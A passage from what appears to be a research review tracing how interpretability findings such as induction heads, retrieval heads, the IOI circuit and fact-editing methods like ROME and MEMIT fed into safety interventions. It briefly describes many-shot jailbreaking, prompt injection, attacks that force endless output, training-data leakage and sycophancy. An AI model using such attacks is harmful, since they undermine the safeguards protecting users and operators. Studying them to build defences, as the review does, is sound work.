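Safety researchers used the idea within about a year and a half. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked why language models imitate mistakes in their prompts. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, as if all positive film reviews were marked negative and vice versa, and measured how often the models classified a new item correctly. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 28 percentage points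 lower after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones.

To find the layers responsible, the researchers first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples until about the middle of the network, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6%. Switching off the late MLP layers instead left it at 38.0%, so the harm came mainly from attention.

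Halawi and colleagues then drew on Olsson and colleagues and hypothesized that the late layers contain "false induction heads". An ordinary induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy of it. A false induction head would match it to earlier items of the same class and copy the wrong label attached to them. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head would attend to those labels on reaching "beet" and promote "sport". To find candidates, they adapted the prefix-matching score. Their version was a head's attention to labels that follow items of the same class, minus its average attention to the other labels.

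*Overthinking the Truth* tested the five heads in GPT-J that scored highest on a toy dataset, about 1% of the model's heads, by setting their outputs to zero. Across 14 other datasets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect example labels by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the five selected heads narrowed the gap by an average of 15.1%, though the gap grew slightly on one hate speech dataset.

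This counts as reuse of a finding, with some qualification. The team used a known mechanism as a pattern for guessing at an unknown one, borrowed its scoring method, and then tested the guess by experiment. They did not switch off the heads that the nonsense test would pick out, and their result would stand even if induction heads did nothing else important. It was also a laboratory demonstration on text classification, and the safety tool came from the other half of the paper. Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues (2023) used and extended the paper's insights to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in the text it processes. Belrose's team worked with predictions from intermediate layers, which does not require knowing about induction heads.

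It is also unclear whether a developer should want to remove these heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how models learn off-by-one addition, where each sum in the prompt is one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. The paper interprets this as the same two steps as in the false-label task: the model works out the ordinary answer, then applies a change inferred from the examples. Using path patching, it also identified two further groups of heads that help to process false examples. If similar heads carry out harmful imitation and the legitimate learning of unusual rules, removing them would reduce both. For example, a user who deliberately redefines labels in a prompt wants the behaviour that Halawi's team suppressed.

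### Failing to repeat and failing to stop

When asked to repeat a single word many times, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text, even though the task seems ideal for induction heads. In certain cases this text has included passages memorized from the training data, which is a privacy and security problem. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to a mechanism other than induction heads.

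Many transformers attend heavily to the first token of any text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink and think it helps the model produce fluent text. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in an early MLP layer then greatly enlarge the marked token's vector. Later heads then attend to it. In a long run of identical words, the first attention layer doesn't distinguish the repeated word from a first token, so the same neurons respond and sinks form where there should be none.

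Their repair takes such a neuron's activation at the second token of the prompt, where normally no sink forms, and writes that value over the neuron's activation at every later position. Across five standard benchmarks and three models, the repair changed scores by less than one percentage point in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest loss was 1.8 points, on a test of truthfulness. The team calls the changes negligible, although all five of Mistral 7B's scores fell. They showed that the repair works on example prompts but did not measure how often it succeeds. They acknowledge that it leaves part of the underlying weakness in place and that they don't know how sinks lead models to leak training data.

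This is a good example of interpretability leading to a fix, but induction heads had no part in it. Yona and colleagues cite the 2022 paper once, as background, alongside *Zoom In*, for the general aim of finding causal relationships inside networks. They based their fix on the earlier discovery of attention sinks, which they extended themselves, but they still had to locate the responsible neurons separately in each model.

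The opposite fault, in which a model repeats itself and can't stop, is much more closely connected to induction heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) treats endless output as a security problem because it wastes computing power, and an attacker who can trigger it can make a service slow or expensive. The survey describes a 2025 method called induction head descaling. According to the theory behind it, induction heads sometimes dominate the logits and leave the other heads little influence. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely, until the model gives almost all of the probability to a single token. The method directly reuses the finding about induction heads by scaling down their contribution.

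Induction heads are probably not the whole cause of repetition. The same survey reports that Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found two separate mechanisms that sustain repetition, only one of which resembles in-context learning. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers that contain induction heads with the layers that contain neurons active during repetition. The two sets of layers overlapped to some extent in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in the Pythia and LLaMA models. Scaling down induction heads may therefore stop some loops but not others.

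### Retrieval heads and hallucination

The longest line of descent runs through a different kind of head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, wanted to know how models find one relevant sentence in a very long document. They hid a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, asked a question that only the needle could answer, and recorded what each head attended to as the model wrote its reply. A head gets credit for a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle at the moment the model writes the same token:

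retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied ÷ all tokens in the needle

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. When Wu and colleagues switched off the top 50 heads, around 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. The models still wrote fluent sentences but invented the content. Switching off random heads did much less harm. Models derived from the same base model, for example by chat training, had nearly the same retrieval heads, with a correlation above 0.8 between their head scores. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. A safety team could therefore reuse a base model's list of retrieval heads for its chat version, but would have to make a new list for another company's model.

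Wu and colleagues name two inspirations, induction heads and CopyNet, a 2016 network built to copy words from input to output. They reasoned that if special heads are responsible for in-context learning, other special heads might be responsible for retrieval. An induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas a retrieval head picks out whatever answers the question, even if nothing in the text has repeated. The team borrowed the expectation that a few heads would handle retrieval, and a rough idea of how. This is a weaker form of reuse than acting on induction heads themselves.

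Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, turned retrieval heads into a method against hallucination, which in this setting means producing statements that the facts or the supplied document do not support. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the retrieval heads switched off. The second version is prone to making things up, so the method favours tokens that the normal version prefers more strongly than the damaged one does:

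new score = (1 + α) × log(normal probability) − α × log(damaged probability)

In an invented example, a document names a town's mayor as Ortiz, but the model learned the name of an earlier mayor, Price, in training. Normally it gives Price a probability of 0.5 and Ortiz 0.4. Without its retrieval heads it can't use the document well, and gives Price 0.8 and Ortiz 0.1. With α set to 1, the formula squares the normal probability and divides it by the probability without those heads. Price then scores 0.25 ÷ 0.8 = 0.31 and Ortiz scores 0.16 ÷ 0.1 = 1.6, so the model now answers Ortiz. In the main version of the method, α rises when the model is uncertain about the next token.

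Gema and colleagues compared this decoding method with several others. One of these, context-aware decoding, also contrasts two runs of the model, but it leaves the document out of the second run and requires no knowledge of attention heads. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mixed.

| Test | Normal decoding | With retrieval heads contrasted | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions that conflict with a memorized phrase | 65.9 | 74.1 | not applicable |
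| Factual consistency of summaries | 47.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Answering from a document with altered facts | 60.6 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Answering from an ordinary document | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Following instructions that a program can check | 70.2 | 68.4 | not applicable |

When there was a document to leave out, the cruder method did better on two of three tests. Knowing about retrieval heads helped most when there was no separate document, as in the first row. The method made little difference on questions the model has to answer from memory.

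Under the rule of going back one step, the finding behind this intervention is Wu and colleagues'. Gema and colleagues praise the discovery of induction heads in their related work section, but they chose which heads to mask by retrieval score. Outside safety, *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same kind of score to try to make models better at handling long texts.

### Function-vector heads and the correction

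*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, February 2025) is the most thorough test of the 2022 paper's broad claim. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other teams had described in 2023 and 2024. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Researchers compute it by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate the task. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes the model do the task without any examples.

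Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads with a form of activation patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap. But heads that scored high on one measure generally scored fairly high on the other, so an experimenter who removes many induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads by accident.

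Earlier experiments had not accounted for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the leading function-vector heads, the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples barely declined. In models with more than a billion parameters, it declined about as much as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads seriously impaired this ability, and more so in larger models.

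This result is compatible with the original measurements. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and by that measure Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models, though less clearly as size increased. The apparent conflict arose because people also use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two meanings and said that they go together on average, but the two turned out to depend on different heads. Many function-vector heads did behave like induction heads early in training and change later, while none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction may help models develop the more abstract mechanism.

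The correction matters most for attempts to stop a large model from learning a harmful task from examples by switching off its induction heads. Nobody in this chain built such an intervention, but it would rely on the part of the claim that failed and would probably have little effect.

The interventions that researchers built depend less on the broad claim. Halawi and colleagues selected heads by how they treated wrong labels and tested them on the outcome they cared about, so their results don't depend on it. Their explanation might need revision, because heads that respond to a whole class of items may well overlap with function-vector heads, and their control for random heads would not detect this. (Steinhardt co-wrote both papers.) The evidence for retrieval heads comes from direct tests of retrieval, so only the analogy that suggested them has become weaker. Induction heads perform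 literal repetition by definition, so scaling them down remains a reasonable treatment for loops. But *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* still supports this treatment with evidence that induction heads are the fundamental operators of learning from a few examples, a year after Yin and Steinhardt attributed similar evidence to the overlap between the two kinds of head.

### Many-shot prompting

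The broad claim should have been most useful to safety work against many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, someone fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern despite its safety training. The attack exploits in-context learning, as did the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, which was similar but small and harmless.

Work on defences has made little visible use of the mechanism. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) introduces in-context learning in general terms and describes its mechanisms as "still an area of active research". It also reproduces a finding by Anil and colleagues, who first described the attack, that its effectiveness grows with the number of examples according to a power law. That law relates the length of a prompt to the probability of a harmful reply, and would hold whichever heads were responsible.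 Researchers who regard the mechanism as unsettled can hardly base a defence on it, and their caution was sensible given what Yin and Steinhardt found in the same year.

Broader surveys follow the same pattern. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) explains the two heads in its review of how to interpret models, and says that researchers believe them to be critical for in-context learning. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues uses induction heads as a case study three times, to illustrate feature extraction, circuit discovery and the study of training. Its chapter on safety applications is instead organized around concept erasure, knowledge editing, steering and monitoring. Induction heads have influenced the field as a standard teaching example, but this use doesn't involve changing a model.

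### What would have happened without the 2022 paper

Without the paper by Olsson and colleagues, the field would still have had the 2021 description of induction heads by Elhage and colleagues, but not the test on random tokens, the evidence from many models or the link to in-context learning. We can only guess what would have followed, but some guesses are fairly safe.

Without the discovery of induction heads, the repair for repeated words would still exist unchanged, because it depended on attention sinks. The work on many-shot prompting would also be unchanged. Wu and colleagues would probably still have found retrieval heads, because CopyNet also inspired them, the needle test was already popular, and their score measures copying directly, without reference to induction. The decoding method of Gema and colleagues would still have followed from the discovery of retrieval heads.

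Halawi and colleagues would have lost more without the work of Olsson and colleagues. Their analysis of layers did not rely on it and would have led them to the late attention heads anyway. Someone who then looked at what those heads attend to might have noticed the wrong labels. But the research on induction heads gave them a hypothesis about what to look for and the score that picked out five heads from more than 400. Without these, the search would have been slower and perhaps less successful. Induction head descaling is the only intervention here that requires the concept of induction heads, and even its inventors might have managed with the 2021 description. Of the later papers, Yin and Steinhardt's depended most on the work of Olsson and colleagues, because its purpose was to check whether the explanation given there was right.

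## The indirect object identification circuit: does it carry over to other tasks and models?

Wang and colleagues found several induction heads in a larger circuit, the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task itself doesn't matter for safety, so the circuit is useful for safety only if something in it carries over to other behaviours or models.

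The circuit might carry over in three ways. Another task might use the same heads, but only within the same model or a closely related one, because a head's number in GPT-2 Small doesn't identify a corresponding head in a different network. A different model might follow the same algorithm using different heads. Or a model might contain the same types of components, such as heads that copy a name, but combine them differently.

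### How GPT-2 Small picks the name

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. In the example, the heads do this as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by attending to "went", which an earlier head has marked as the word after "John".
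2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John", pick up this record and pass it on to the name mover heads.
3. The name mover heads attend to the earlier names. Because of the record, they largely ignore "John", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, which raises its logit.

The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

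Wang and colleagues also found two other groups of heads. Negative name mover heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, and the researchers speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong. When they switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers named the eight most influential of these "backup name mover heads".

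Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. Self-repair is a problem for safety interventions that remove components, because a developer could correctly identify the heads behind a harmful behaviour, switch them off and find that the behaviour continues.

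### How well the circuit explains the model

The main test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's performance. For the IOI circuit, researchers usually express it as a ratio:

faithfulness = logit difference of the circuit alone ÷ logit difference of the full model

The circuit of 26 heads achieved a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. A circuit can score well and still be missing parts, because the model may contain another group of heads that could do the task on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the effects. When they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, performance fell about equally in both. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap between the two,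 they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled.

The 87% depends on how the test is run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small variations. The original version replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output at the same position in sentences containing three unrelated names.

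| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace values at every position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit rates the right name above the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model does. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. The first change, cutting connections, challenges the original claim most because Wang and colleagues specified the circuit by its connections, which makes this the closest test of what they proposed. The scores also varied widely between sentences, and Miller and colleagues concluded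 that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

They don't think any one version of the test is the correct one, because different versions test the circuit on different tasks. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit would also need the parts that supply it.

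### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

If the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers had used the circuit to predict when the model would fail, though they admit that someone could have found such simple examples without it.

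In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit alone on sentences like these and found that it did better than the full model.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
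| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The surprisingly good scores are an artefact of the test. In the original circuit, the only name with a connection to the duplicate token heads is the second "John". The test disables every connection outside the circuit, which removes the information that "Mary" occurs more than once. The circuit can then suppress only "John", which happens to be the correct name to suppress. In the full model, the same heads receive information about both names and divide their attention between them.

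Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to find the circuit again from the new sentences. All 26 heads reappeared in the same roles, and each extra "Mary" added 10 connections to the original 110. The three-step algorithm did not carry over, because it would discard both names and have nothing left to output. One early head seems to favour whichever name came first, but how the model usually reaches the right answer is still partly unexplained.

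Other changes to the sentences have given less encouraging results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. It also cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a circuit for each prompt separately and found that the circuits fell into families. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends analysing each template separately. The 2022 circuit came from 15 templates pooled together, so it may partly be a blend of several circuits.

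### From names to coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence that the circuit is useful beyond its own task. In the paper's second task, Colored Objects, the model sees one solved example, then a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and must give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small is poor at this, so Merullo et al. used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and first looked for the IOI circuit there. They found all the same types of head. The one notable difference was that the negative head lowered the logit of the wrong name, "John", instead of the correct one, "Mary", so it helped.

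They then traced the colour task by path patching and compared the most important heads in each circuit. Of the 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and uses the repetition to control what the mover heads copy. Of the other seven heads, three inhibition heads and the negative head steer the model away from the repeated name in the name task. The remaining three are "content gatherer" heads, which direct the movers towards the right colour in the colour task.

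GPT-2 Medium predicted the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although its prediction was always one of the three colours on the list. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would suggest. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

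The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so nobody could use this method to correct a model without already knowing the answers. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it is unsurprising that pointing it at the wrong colours raised accuracy, in this case to 78.1%. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is more informative because these heads work mainly through other heads. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit, which was found on a different task in a smaller model.

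Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its solution looked similar to the one for names, so 78% isn't an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. In an appendix, they compared the IOI circuit with two less similar tasks in GPT-2 Medium and found that each shared only a few general-purpose components with it. In the greater-than task, where the model completes a range of years with a later year, 3 of the 18 important components also belonged to the IOI circuit, and all three were induction heads. They found essentially no overlap between the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small. In the task of naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 components overlapped, and these were mover heads, which copied the capital to the output.

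We may learn little about a particular task even from a large overlap between circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then compared how much accuracy on each task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed another task's circuit. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with one method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models seem to need for everything.

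Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads in their main experiment, so this doesn't overturn their result. But it does suggest that removing the circuit behind a harmful behaviour might damage unrelated abilities almost as much as the behaviour itself. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, so the examples had little circuitry in common that could be removed.

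A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73% of the heads that represent a task were the same across two styles of prompt, and that these shared heads produced the same output for both. When unrelated tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed. Researchers who find shared heads therefore still have to check what each one does in the new task.

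### Longer training and larger models

Developers keep training their models, which could make a list of heads obsolete even for the model it came from. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied this in Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over roles like this one, and performance held steady. The researchers suggest that self-repair may be involved but did not test this.

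Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the IOI circuit, to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. The results stayed fairly stable up to 300 billion training tokens, and were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. One small difference was that the 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Another was that heads of the type that lowered the right name's logit in GPT-2 Small lowered the wrong name's in Pythia. This is good evidence that the algorithm and the types of component can stay the same when the particular heads change, though only for a simple task in one family of models.

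The overlap between tasks seems less likely to hold in larger models. Merullo and colleagues also listed, for both the name task and the colour task, the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads in GPT-2 XL were still movers, and several behaved the same way in both tasks even though they weren't among the most important for colours. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same heads.

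*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Different kinds of instruction-following tasks shared a general mechanism, but most of the critical heads and neurons were specific to one task.

No study here traces the IOI circuit in a model as large as those companies deploy. The nearest, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% at giving the letter of the right answer, barely above chance, while the large one scored 68%. A circuit from the smaller model could not have explained this ability, because that model didn't have it.

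The techniques did carry over. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that together recovered most of the model's performance when patched. The most important type of head attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output, much as name movers copy a name. But the researchers' explanation of these heads was incomplete. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, their simplified account recovered only a third to a half of the effect, and with numbers the heads didn't seem to help at all. They also warn that later components may compensate for a patch, and that this self-repair could distort their measurements.

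### When different circuits do the same job

Recent studies usually find circuits with an algorithm and compare them by their connections. A common measure is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

IOI and many other circuits look unstable when measured by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 50 in common score 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average scores between 0.30 and 0.66. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) repeated the search on IOI and other tasks, changing only the random starting point. Pairs of circuits overlapped more than they would by chance, but the set of connections common to all of them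 kept shrinking as the number of runs grew. Instability may also grow with model size, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that drawing a new sample of prompts changed circuits more in larger models.

But a low score doesn't prove the model works differently. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task similar to the test for induction heads, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that a model has many interchangeable routes and that the extraction algorithm keeps a somewhat arbitrary selection of them. As a check, they trained small models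 to use two different rules and used their tests to tell the two apart correctly.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable analysis choices, such as the metric and the type of ablation, on only one task in GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuits differed in function as well as structure, though they were more alike than random circuits of the same size. The study changed the method of analysis, whereas Makou and colleagues changed the input. Its results agree with Miller and colleagues' finding that analysis choices partly determine what a circuit has to do. A circuit that appears under only one set of choices would be a poor basis for a safety intervention.

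### Safety interventions that use the circuit

None of these studies changes or monitors the IOI circuit to make a model safer. The misleading sentences that Wang and colleagues constructed come closest to a practical use of the finding itself, since they show when a model will fail, but the failure is harmless. The intervention on the colour task counts as finding reuse because it relied on an earlier finding to change a model's behaviour, but its purpose was not safety. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues mentions the circuit alongside induction heads in its history of the field.

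Its closest follow-up in safety research is *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for attention heads involved in both lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It borrows Merullo and colleagues' idea that a small set of heads may do similar work in different tasks, and confirms the heads' effects in its larger models with path patching in the style of the IOI study. It found the heads through a new search, so it reuses the earlier method but not the earlier heads.

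*CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to reduce toxic and sycophantic output in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. These circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features found for those behaviours and have no connection to IOI. The paper also offers a way around the instability of circuits, which is to average over many features when building steering vectors, so that differences in individual connections matter less. When the researchers repeated the search with new examples, the two sets of connections had Jaccard scores of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction).

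To use the IOI finding directly, a safety team would therefore have to borrow the types of component or the algorithm and locate the heads again in its own model, as Guo and colleagues did with the lookup layers for factual recall. Inhibition heads are perhaps the most promising to reuse, because a mechanism that stops a model from copying certain words could matter for private or harmful text. The team would also have to check for backup heads before relying on any change, since switching off the heads that copy the name, the obvious intervention, barely affected the result in GPT-2 Small.

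## Factual recall: from locating facts to editing them

Less than two years after Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory, researchers could rewrite thousands of facts in a language model by changing its weights directly. Locating where a model stores a fact and then changing it there looks like the clearest route from a narrow finding to an intervention. But the editing methods drew on two separate claims, a general view of what MLP layers do and a measurement of which layers matter for a particular fact. Later tests have cast much more doubt on the measurement than on the general view.

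### MLP layers as memories

An MLP layer has two matrices of weights, one before its nonlinear function and one after it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated the first matrix as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

layer output = f(input · keys) · values

Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The better the input matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the residual stream. The model in the study had 16 layers, each with 4,096 of these pairs.

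To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 of them at random and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in each key's texts and found at least one for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial. One key, for example, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

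The evidence about the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text best matching its key. In the lower ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In the upper layers, they matched about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top word differed from the top word of every individual pair.

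The study therefore supports the idea that MLP layers match patterns and return associated information, but it doesn't show that a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, in any particular place.

### Causal tracing and the Space Needle

Meng and colleagues looked for that place with causal tracing, their noise-and-restore procedure. It measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back when they restore some of the activations:

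tracing effect = P(right answer with noise and restored activations) − P(right answer with noise)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the output of a few MLP layers raised the probability to 0.401, the tracing effect would be 0.400, or about 43% of what the noise had removed.

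Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the model's state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Near the same place, restoring only the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

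### Rewriting one fact, then thousands

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It changes the second matrix, W, in a single MLP layer. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations that enter W at the last token. This average is the key, k.
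2. Search for an output, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much of what else it predicts about the Space Needle.
3. Change W so that it returns v when it receives k.

Apart from a correction for how often different keys occur, the third step is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to the key's overlap with k. A key at right angles to k is unaffected, while one that overlaps by a fifth gets a fifth of the change. An edit can therefore leave most facts unchanged but still alter closely related ones.

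Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, where each edit replaces a true fact with a false one. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down slightly from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the target fact just as reliably, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

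"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. ROME worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where the tracing effects were also largest. The paper treats this match as evidence that the researchers understood both where and how a model stores facts.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates a single update for a large batch of new facts, whereas ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT minimizes the total error on new and existing facts, using a sample of ordinary text to represent the existing ones. It spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J were layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing had identified. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats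 the two methods as versions of one objective, except that ROME requires an exact match to each new value and MEMIT accepts the closest overall fit.

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, and the true answer still had the higher probability for 73.7% of similar subjects. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, both figures were about 50%, which is chance level.

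### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

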